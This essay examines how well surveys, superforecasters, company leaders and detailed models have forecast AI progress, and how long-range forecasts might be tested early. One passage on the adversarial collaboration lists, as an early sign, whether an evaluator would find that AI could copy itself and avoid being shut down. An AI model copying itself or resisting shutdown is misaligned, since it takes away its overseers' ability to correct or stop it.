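AI Impacts asks the researchers in its surveys about narrower milestones as well as human-level AI. In June 2023 Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the 2016 survey's forecasts of 32 milestones, using the year by which experts thought each was 50% likely. He judged the forecasts "just right". The experts had dated six milestones too early and six too late, and only one result fell outside their 90% ranges. AI had not beaten people at the video game Angry Birds, though they had been 90% sure it would have by then. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which is when Alexander's judges thought it first did.

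The 2022 survey asked a mostly new group of researchers the same questions, and their forecasts were much less accurate. By June 2023, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all sooner than the researchers expected. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached that early.

AI had already reached some of the nine milestones before the survey. For example, an AI beat top poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this in 2027. They may have assumed that nobody would ask about something that had already happened. To test this explanation, Alexander looked at five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey. The researchers had predicted that these would take four to ten years.

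He suggests that people choose a wait that sounds reasonable for a task's difficulty, regardless of the year they are asked. In both surveys, respondents put tasks that sounded easy about three years away, medium ones five to ten, and hard ones about fifty. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if researchers had always named the same wait, and not at all if they had kept to the same date. The 2016 group may therefore have looked accurate partly because AI progress happened to match a standard guess.

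The researchers also did poorly at predicting the order in which AI would master the tasks, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted and actual order. They expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but people could still beat AI at it in June 2023.

Grace and colleagues found that researchers' dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved earlier by only one year on average between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though ChatGPT was released between them. For 11 of the tasks, the dates moved later. Over the same period, the date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier. If the researchers had learned that AI was improving faster, it is odd that they changed their most distant forecast so much more than their nearer ones.

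"Just right" also no longer describes the forecasts for the hardest 2016 milestones. The 2016 survey predicted that AI would prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal by 2066, a date that could not yet have turned out too early or too late in 2023. The 2022 survey put this milestone at 2037, and the 2023 survey put it at about 2045. In May 2026 an AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. A mathematician wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". By that standard, the 2016 forecast was forty years too late.

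The same mathematician bet that AI would soon solve many more problems that people couldn't dismiss as easier than they looked, and within months it did.

### Forecasts for 2025

A group of people who follow AI closely made better forecasts over a single year. AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the values of several measures at the end of 2025, and the research group Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results.

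| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
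| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and the one for software repairs was too high. Some forecasters had an advantage because OpenAI's o3 model came out while the survey was open. It raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to 71.7%. The organisers later updated the survey's starting scores to include o3's results.

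The forecasts were least accurate for revenue. The starting figure was out of date because OpenAI's share of it came from August 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure was $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion, while revenue actually grew almost fivefold.

The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave probabilities of 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Three questions are too few to draw much from, but test scores were evidently easier to forecast than a company's judgments of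 its own products.

These forecasters mostly came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and they weren't typical AI researchers. Half of them expected machines able to do every task by 2030. That expectation doesn't explain their accuracy, because those who expected human-level AI after 2030 did as well as the rest, and if anything slightly better.

### Todd's comparison

By autumn 2026, forecasts from more groups could be compared. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and himself. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

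| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competition programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
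| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

In August 2025, Todd made a higher FrontierMath forecast than most of his fellow AI experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. More than half a year before that, AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, a year earlier than Todd's deadline. Todd and the panel were therefore no more accurate, despite having the extra months of news.

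He gives two reasons for being slow. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he wasn't sure that this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated gains in test scores as if each percentage point were equally hard. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, slow near 0% and 100% and fast in the middle. Forecasters can straighten the curve by working with

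log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of questions that AI answers correctly. On this scale, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

If the FrontierMath score rises from 2% to 40% in a year, a straight line through the raw scores gives just under 70% nine months later. A straight line in log-odds gives 90%, close to the 94% that AI reached. But if the starting score is o3's 24% instead of 2%, the log-odds line gives only 54%. Forecasters who use log-odds still have to choose a starting score, and here that choice changes the forecast more than the choice of formula does.

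Todd's comparison isn't neutral. He chose the forecasts, and he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so a finding that others expected progress to be too slow supports his own view. But he also scores five of his own formal forecasts. Three were within his stated ranges or on track to be, and in the other two, progress was much faster than he had forecast. One of the three, his median of $225 billion for the leading companies' annualized revenue at the end of 2026, may still prove too high.

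### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Several groups forecast when AI would solve another, and all of them predicted a date much later than the actual one.

According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September 2026. As many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it together. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI, and it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib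 communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

The forecasts asked for different things:

| Who | What had to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI could solve long-standing problems such as a Millennium problem | 50% by about 2054 |
| Expert panel, August–September 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially assists | 60% by 2040 |
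| Metaculus forecasters | AI, working independently, settles a Millennium problem, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median December 2035 |

The first row comes from AI Impacts' 2024 survey, as Todd reports it. Its question may be the easiest of the three to satisfy. Grace and colleagues explain that in the 2023 survey, a task was "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year, even if no lab actually did. If the 2024 survey used the same definition, a solution in September 2026 means the task was feasible by about September 2025, less than a year after researchers forecast that it was three decades away.

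The 2054 date may be based on only a few people's answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked each respondent about only four of the 39 tasks, so each task got about 250 answers. With the same design, 1,580 respondents would give about 160 answers per task.

The date also fits badly with the rest of the survey. The same researchers gave 2042 for machines that can do every task, 12 years before their date for a Millennium problem. Respondents seem to have answered each question separately, without comparing the dates. A less likely explanation is that they took "every task" to mean only tasks people can do, which would exclude problems people had failed to solve. The 2023 survey had a smaller inconsistency of the same kind, with 2047 for every task and about 2050 for a Millennium problem.

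The question put to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the same panel that gave timelines in spring 2026, allows a human mathematician to do much of the work. LEAP (2025) quotes the question, and the Riemann proof clearly meets its wording. The median expert gave a 60% chance of such a result by 2040, according to the abstract of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and a 20% chance by 2030, according to a summary by Aigazine.

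Those two answers show how misleading a single score can be. The outcome is yes for both dates, so the 60% forecast for 2040 gets a Brier score of 0.16 and the 20% forecast for 2030 gets 0.64. The experts look fairly good if judged only on 2040 and bad if judged only on 2030, although both answers express the same view of how soon AI would succeed.

At a constant yearly rate, a 20% chance by the end of 2030 implies about a 5% chance by November 2026, and the survey's median of 2054 implies between 4 and 5%. The two forecasts sound very different, but they implied nearly the same low chance of what happened. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027, which he calls "woefully off". He had thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

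The Metaculus (2024) question has the strictest wording and may still be open. It requires the AI to be "operating independently", which is doubtful for the Riemann hypothesis because Alpöge guided the work until Claude outpaced him near the end (Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The Navier–Stokes solution fits that requirement better, but a journal also has to publish the proof, which takes time. Yet the 17 people who answered this harder question chose 2035, about 19 years before the researchers' date. A forecaster could do even worse on a question about the prize itself, because the Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) decides under its own rules, keeps its deliberations confidential and doesn't have to explain its decisions to the people whose solutions it evaluates.

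The researchers' forecasts look less accurate if the survey question is read more loosely. "Long-standing unsolved problems" could include many problems besides the Millennium problems, and *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) counted 717 named open problems in papers whose authors had made substantial use of AI. By August 2026, only 103 of these were still open and another 93 were partly resolved. The solved problems included one that Paul Erdős posed in 1943 and one in geometry and analysis from 1964.

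Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted this. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". One correct prediction doesn't prove that Schmidt knew something others didn't, since enough people make confident claims about AI that someone was likely to be right.

### A compute model and a scenario

Some forecasters spent months building an explicit account of how AI would develop, rather than giving quick answers to a survey. Two of these accounts are old enough to check in part.

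In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote a report that estimated when someone could afford to train an AI as capable as a person. According to Alexander's summary, Cotra estimated how much computing the human brain does and how much more it would take to train an AI that does the same amount. She then projected how fast computing would get cheaper and how much more people would spend on AI. The forecast was the year in which the budget would cover the cost of training. Because every input was uncertain, the result was a range of possible years, with a 50% chance that someone could afford the training by 2052.

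Two years later Cotra moved her own median to 2040, for what Alexander counts as four reasons. About one and a half of them amounted to language models being more impressive than she had expected. Another was that she now required less of the AI. The rest were corrections to the model, including one to the 2020 price of computing, which she had set too high. Luu had criticised the model for depending on that kind of estimate.

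Alexander had hoped that a detailed model would keep a forecast steady while the news changed, but the date moved by 12 years in two years. Still, an explicit model lets people see which part was wrong, whereas a survey respondent's move from 2060 to 2047 doesn't. Cotra is also a good short-range forecaster, having come third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, but her first long-range date didn't last.

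*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the speed of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that, overall, progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July 2026, further data had raised that figure to about 75%. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on pace.

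The result depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions by type and gave each group equal weight. Weighting every prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They were grading their own work, so it is reassuring that they preferred the less favorable figure.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, its events would take about 1.5 times as long to arrive, counting from its publication in April 2025. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, during 2027. The start of 2027 was 21 months after publication, and 21 divided by 0.65 is about 32, which moves the start of this period to late 2027. The end moves to mid-2029 in the same way. Without counting any help from AI itself, the authors expected somewhat slower progress than this, because growth in computing and staff would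 slow down.

*AI 2027* underestimated AI revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd still ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he looked at. Critics had considered it wildly fast, but it overestimated the pace of progress by perhaps a third.

### Claims that came too soon

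Some forecasts were plainly too fast. The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks well-known claims about AI, and by September 2026 it had graded five of its 11. The only hit was a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. Its four misses were:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
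- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

One in five looks far worse than Todd's verdict that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, partly because the two score claims differently. The Ledger marks a claim as missed if the event hasn't happened by the deadline, while Todd looks at how late the event is. He suggests reading "six months" from a company leader as six to 18 months. Amodei's claim about code fits that rule if it is read as being about his own company. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the head of Anthropic's programming tool said in January 2026 that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Most other companies were far below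 that. Hinton's claim about radiologists doesn't fit the rule, since it was already five years overdue.

The Ledger includes only five claims, and it picks the most prominent ones, which are likelier than most to be wrong. Todd may have been generous to the leaders, since he was mainly comparing them with people whose forecasts had been much too slow. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that AI was six to 12 months from handling most software engineering from start to finish, so that claim can be scored in January 2027, when his range ends.

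Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd, who wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while, agrees that there hasn't been one. This counts for less than a correct forecast of a surprise, since assuming no change would have given the same answer. But most people who expected rapid progress in AI didn't expect mass unemployment to follow, though they might easily have done so.

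Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's observation that models become impressive as fast as optimists expect but useful only as fast as sceptics expect. The results for 2025 partly support this, since test scores rose about as forecast and public concern hardly grew. Revenue is an exception, because customers were paying for AI sooner than even enthusiasts expected.

### One miss or a pattern?

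Forecasters have mostly expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did. A single mistake could have skewed many of their forecasts, or their usual methods could be unsuited to AI.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament may have made one mistake rather than four, because AI's abilities tend to improve together. A better model is usually better at mathematics, reading and programming, so a forecaster who underestimates overall progress will miss on all of them. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen, which would be an extremely poor forecast. If the same advance was bound to bring all four, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities, which is still a bad miss but one that a sensible forecaster could make.

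If so, the next error could be in the opposite direction. Experts had underestimated how fast solar power and batteries would get cheaper, but a forecaster in 2022 who concluded that clean technology always beats expectations would have been too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture. In the tournament, the domain experts may have forecast AI more accurately because they were more optimistic about technology in general. Alexander worries that people use the poor record of forecasts as an excuse to favor the view they already held. Those who expect AI later say that forecasters fall for hype, while those who expect it sooner say that forecasters can't imagine change.

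Forecasters kept underestimating AI progress, which suggests the errors may have a deeper cause. The expert panel made its forecasts in August and September 2025, when its members could already have known about the olympiad gold medal that nearly everyone in the 2022 tournament had thought unlikely. They still expected much slower progress in mathematics than occurred. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy had likewise found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on AI tests. Metaculus forecasts also beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by less on AI questions than on questions overall. Alexander cites score gaps of 0.88 for 56 AI questions and 1.25 for all 1,373, though the AI questions may have been harder.

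Superforecasters typically start from how often similar things have happened. One Millennium problem has been solved in 25 years, which suggests about a 4% chance each year that someone will solve another. That is close to what the survey and the panel implied. But this rate is based on how quickly human mathematicians work, so it stops being a guide once thousands of AI agents can work on the same problem. The people who relied most on such reasoning also underestimated AI the most.

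A shared cause explains why so many forecasts failed at once in 2022, but not why the panel made the same kind of mistake three years later. Still, there have been only a few separate rounds of forecasts. If each round were equally likely to err in either direction, three in a row would err in the same direction a quarter of the time.

Past data can still help forecast AI. The assumptions that failed were that nothing would change and that progress would return to its old speed. AI Digest's respondents mostly expected steep gains in test scores to continue, and over one year they were close. For jobs and GDP, though, assuming no change was right. The evidence suggests that forecasters have given too little weight to recent trends in what AI can do, but not that everything about AI will arrive early.

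Forecasters may already be correcting themselves. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he fixed his two mistakes at the end of 2025. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that its experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. If they raised their expectations enough, we can't use the old pattern of misses to predict how their new forecasts will miss.

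The tournament's next large set of questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the domain experts at 9%. The two groups will score almost the same on this question unless he does, in which case the superforecasters will do only slightly worse than the experts on the Brier score but much worse on the logarithmic one.

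## Ways to test a forecast before the outcome is known

The 2022 tournament also asked about human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave it a 1% chance and the median domain expert 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction needs to know now which figure to trust. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that take weeks or years instead of most of a century. All of these tests check something easier to establish than whether the forecast is right.

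### Trusting people who are accurate over short periods

The simplest test is to score forecasters on questions that resolve soon, then see what the most accurate ones predict for the distant future. The tournament's organisers planned for this by asking the same people about 2024, 2030 and 2050, so they could eventually compare accuracy across the three dates.

After the first 38 questions settled, the Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

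The institute compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their long-run forecasts. This comparison can't show whether short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy, because nobody has measured long-run accuracy yet. If the most accurate quarter of forecasters had put the chance of extinction at 1% and the least accurate quarter at 10%, someone who thinks skill carries over to long-run questions would lean towards 1%. But accurate and inaccurate forecasters held similar views, so the test gives no reason to prefer either figure, even if skill carries over perfectly.

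The test could also have missed a real relationship. A score from 38 questions is partly luck, and luck weakens any correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from skill. If reliability were 0.3, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.16. With 169 people, chance often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction. The participants were also hard to tell apart by accuracy, since the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

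Beliefs about extinction are hard to measure too. In a related survey, members of the public gave risks about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when asked for percentages. Nobody had tested whether the tournament's participants were affected as much, but one of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect because the experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

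The result also depends on which short-run questions count. Someone deciding whom to trust on AI could reasonably look only at the AI questions. They would then favour the domain experts, who did better on those questions and also forecast more risk from AI. But a handful of related questions is weak evidence for choosing between forecasts of 1% and 6%.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

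Prizes for accuracy don't work well when the outcome won't be known for decades. They work even worse for forecasts of catastrophe, because a forecaster who expects to be paid only if the world survives earns the most by predicting that it will, whatever she believes.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose paying people before the outcome is known for predicting each other's forecasts. The method divides skilled forecasters into two separate groups and scores each person by the squared gap between her forecast and the other group's median. If she thinks the other group is skilled and trying to be right, her best guess at its median is also her best guess at the truth.

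Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can win without doing any research. Suppose three people have to say how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win only if they all give the same number. They could win by researching the question seriously and all answering 500 million, but they could also skip the research and all answer zero. Karger and colleagues propose including someone who everyone knows will do the research, so that the others have to do it too to match her answer.

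Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices less than four weeks ahead. They randomly assigned people to three groups. One competed for prizes based on the actual results, one competed to match a panel of 17 superforecasters, and one simply entered a prize draw. The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations above or below the prize-draw group's average error. Lower numbers mean more accurate forecasts. Even the prize-draw group has a negative median, because a few very bad forecasts raised its average.

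| Basis for the prize | Error of best guesses | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Prize draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Matching the actual results | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| The superforecasters themselves | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters made best guesses about as accurate as those of people who tried to match reality. Their ranges were slightly worse, a difference that chance alone would produce about 3% of the time. That is a drawback for long-range forecasts, whose ranges are often already too narrow.

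Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that the experiment didn't quite test the proposed method. Participants knew the panel they were predicting was better than they were, so they may have treated it as a stand-in for the truth. Two groups of equals might behave differently, and experts might withhold information they doubt the other group has.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

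The second experiment did use two comparable groups. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how much each of 13 policies or policy packages would reduce that number. The teams had no contact with each other but ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83.

They also agreed on forecasts that turned out to be much too low. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The United States reported just under 379,000 in 2020 and just under 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Both teams thought a three-week stay-at-home order would save more lives than any other single policy, though several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues note that the order in their question was stricter than most real orders.

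A little algebra shows why agreement can't reveal an error like this. Suppose the truth is θ, both teams share an error s, and each team has an error of its own, a or b. The gap between their forecasts is

(θ + s + a) − (θ + s + b) = a − b

Reciprocal scoring compares teams' forecasts with each other, so it doesn't detect errors the teams share, however large. Teams that read the same news and the same epidemiological models will share many errors. Someone in the 2022 tournament who correctly expected AI to win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 would have lost points under this scoring for saying so, because hardly anyone else expected it.

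Some forecasters notice this incentive. After the COVID-19 exercise, 7 of the 19 who completed a survey admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they said the differences were small.

The 2022 tournament also had participants predict each other's forecasts, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute says that this skill correlates with short-range accuracy but that its link to long-range accuracy is unclear. The result could also arise because people tend to assume that others agree with them, so those who hold the most common view will seem skilled at predicting others' forecasts, whether or not that view is correct.

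Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of rewarding honest answers that nobody can check, and concluded that the evidence is too weak to recommend any of them yet. In one experiment, players learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, and people paid a flat fee were more truthful. A study intended to test such rewards for long-term forecasting was even less useful, because its participants did worse than random guessing.

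Simply telling people that honesty will earn them more does make their answers more honest. In another experiment, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, but gave 44% when the money was real. Those who were told that a scoring system rewarded truthful answers said they would donate 47%. But this only makes people more honest about what they already know. Someone who says human-level AI will arrive in 2045 is usually being honest, but doesn't know when it will arrive.

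### Settling a question by vote

Some questions are too vague for any official statistic to settle, so organisers ask a panel to vote on them later. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 to its panel of experts. It then asked them what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the closest to reality in December 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-winning novels, does years of research in days and outcompetes any human software engineer.

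The institute's first report said that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, but 23% was the share of their colleagues' votes they expected it to get. Suppose an expert is certain that the moderate scenario will come true, and that 23% of her colleagues will call it rapid anyway. She should answer 23%, though she thinks the rapid scenario has no chance. Similarly, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

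Readers pointed out the mistake in November 2025, and the institute corrected the wording. The corrected figure is much harder to use, because nobody can work out an expert's probability from her predicted vote share alone. The institute could have avoided this by asking for the chance that a majority will choose the rapid scenario. But votes have a deeper weakness that this wouldn't fix, because the panel's standards may change. By 2030, experts may be so used to AI doing research that progress they would have called rapid in 2025 seems moderate to them.

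### Looking for early signs

Two groups that disagree about 2100 may also disagree about what will happen by 2030, and the outcome could show which group understands the subject better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find such a disagreement. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. Existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried participants were all AI experts, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

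The sceptics and the worried participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and proposing early signs that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but they hardly persuaded each other. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with even that drop. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because the public and policymakers had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

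One of the best early signs was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find, by 2030, that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants' forecasts by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The effect is so small because an early sign can be expected to bring the two sides together only if they disagree about how likely it is, and these groups mostly expected similar things in the near term. In the 2022 tournament, too, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range questions. Suppose both sides give some early sign a 20% chance. If it appeared, the worried side would go from 25% to 45% and the sceptics from 1% to 3%, a gap of 42 points. If it didn't, the worried side would fall to 20% and the sceptics to 0.5%, a gap of 19.5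 points. Weighted by their probabilities, these gaps average 24 points, the same as the gap at the start.

Both the sceptics and the worried participants thought human-level AI was likely this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. A test of AI timelines would therefore do little to settle their argument about risk, or vice versa.

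### Choosing better questions

Most early signs reveal little about the outcome, so it helps to measure how much each one would reveal before watching for it for years. In an example from the institute, a worried participant puts the risk of a catastrophe at 25%. She gives an early sign a 20% chance of appearing, and would lower her estimate to 6.2% if it appeared and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. Her expected logarithmic score, where lower is better, is 0.56 now and would be 0.53 once she knew whether the sign had appeared. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would bring the score to zero, so learning about the sign provides about 5% of the improvement that certainty would.

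In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) use a measure of this kind to rank questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They asked each person for events that would change the estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Some of these events depended on earlier ones, so each interview produced a branching tree. McCaslin and colleagues wrote 75 precise questions from the answers. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds.

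McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on forecasting sites. Among questions due by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Their most informative question was whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's lives in some country, for example by keeping at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election. Its answer was worth 3.6% as much as knowing the final answer. The most informative popular question was whether researchers would succeed in aligning very advanced AI, and its answer was worth 0.28% as much.

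The popular questions weren't chosen to reveal anything about extinction, so the comparison makes the new method look better than a fairer one would. There were also only eight raters, and they had to say how they would react to events that hadn't happened. People may not change their minds as much as they predict. Asking the same forecasters for their estimates again in 2030 would test this.

A useful early sign also has to appear soon enough for people to act. Superforecasters wanted to see concrete harm from AI before they worried more, while the experts cared more about whether researchers could control AI. Concrete harm is stronger evidence, but waiting for it leaves less time to respond.

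### One question at five horizons

A more direct approach is to ask for forecasts of the same quantity at several future dates and see how the errors grow, as Tetlock did over 5, 10 and 25 years. In 2022, Metaculus began a tournament that asked for forecasts 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years ahead. According to Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data*, the tournament covered 30 measures of the state of the world, including carbon dioxide emissions, child mortality and spending on AI. Anyone could take part, and nearly 20 professionals with top records on the site answered 20 of the questions.

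The forecasts for 2023 and 2025 can now be checked, though some official figures are still missing. The table compares a few of the professionals' median forecasts for 2025 with later figures. These come from Our World in Data (space launches), the Global Carbon Project (emissions), the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (warheads), the TOP500 ranking (supercomputers) and Epoch AI (training runs). The emissions figure is a projection from late 2025.

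| Quantity | Forecast for 2025 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Objects launched into space | 4,300 | 4,510 |
| Carbon dioxide emissions, billion tonnes | 38.1 | 38.1 |
| Nuclear warheads in military stockpiles | 9,520 | 9,614 |
| Fastest supercomputer, billion billion calculations a second | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Largest AI training run, total calculations | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | About 5 × 10²⁶ |

The forecasts were very accurate for quantities that change slowly, but so were simple rules. SIPRI counted about 9,440 nuclear warheads at the start of 2022, and a forecast of no change would have been within 2% of the 2025 figure. The forecasters did badly on computing. They overestimated the speed of the fastest ranked supercomputer by more than a factor of two, and underestimated the size of the largest AI training run by a factor of about 17. One likely reason is that the money went into private AI data centres,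 which mostly don't appear in the supercomputer ranking.

Even a numerical question can be hard to settle. The professionals forecast 19,000 deaths from terrorism in 2023, and the Global Terrorism Index counted 8,352. The two figures can't be compared, because the forecasters were probably working from the Global Terrorism Database, which counts much more broadly and had been recording around 20,000 deaths a year. The main public record of the cost of sequencing a human genome stopped in 2022, so forecasts of that cost may never be properly scored. Settling a question about 2122 requires someone to still be collecting the same data a century later.

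Another problem is that Metaculus offered prizes for accuracy only on the one-year and three-year questions, $8,000 for each set. For the three longer horizons, it offered $4,000 for good comments. If the forecasts for 2032 turn out much worse, that may be partly because people put less work into them.

University of Waterloo's *The tournament* describes a similar project, in which experts, superforecasters and ordinary people made forecasts in 2022 for 1, 2 and 20 years ahead, then made new ones in 2023 and 2024. Projects like these will eventually show whether the best forecasters at one year are also the best at 20. For now, they provide two or three years of results, so researchers can only estimate accuracy at longer horizons by extrapolating.

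### AI forecasters and old texts

By 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as skilled human forecasters on short-range questions, which makes them useful for testing forecasting methods. Researchers can ask a model thousands of questions, change one thing about the method, and ask the same model again without it remembering its earlier answers. Human forecasters would remember theirs, and few would answer thousands of questions.

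An AI model that forecasts next month's events as well as people do hasn't been shown to be able to forecast 2050, and neither has a superforecaster with a good short-range record. AI models are also trained on the same books, articles and forecasts that people read, so a model that agrees with a panel of experts about human-level AI may just be repeating their views.

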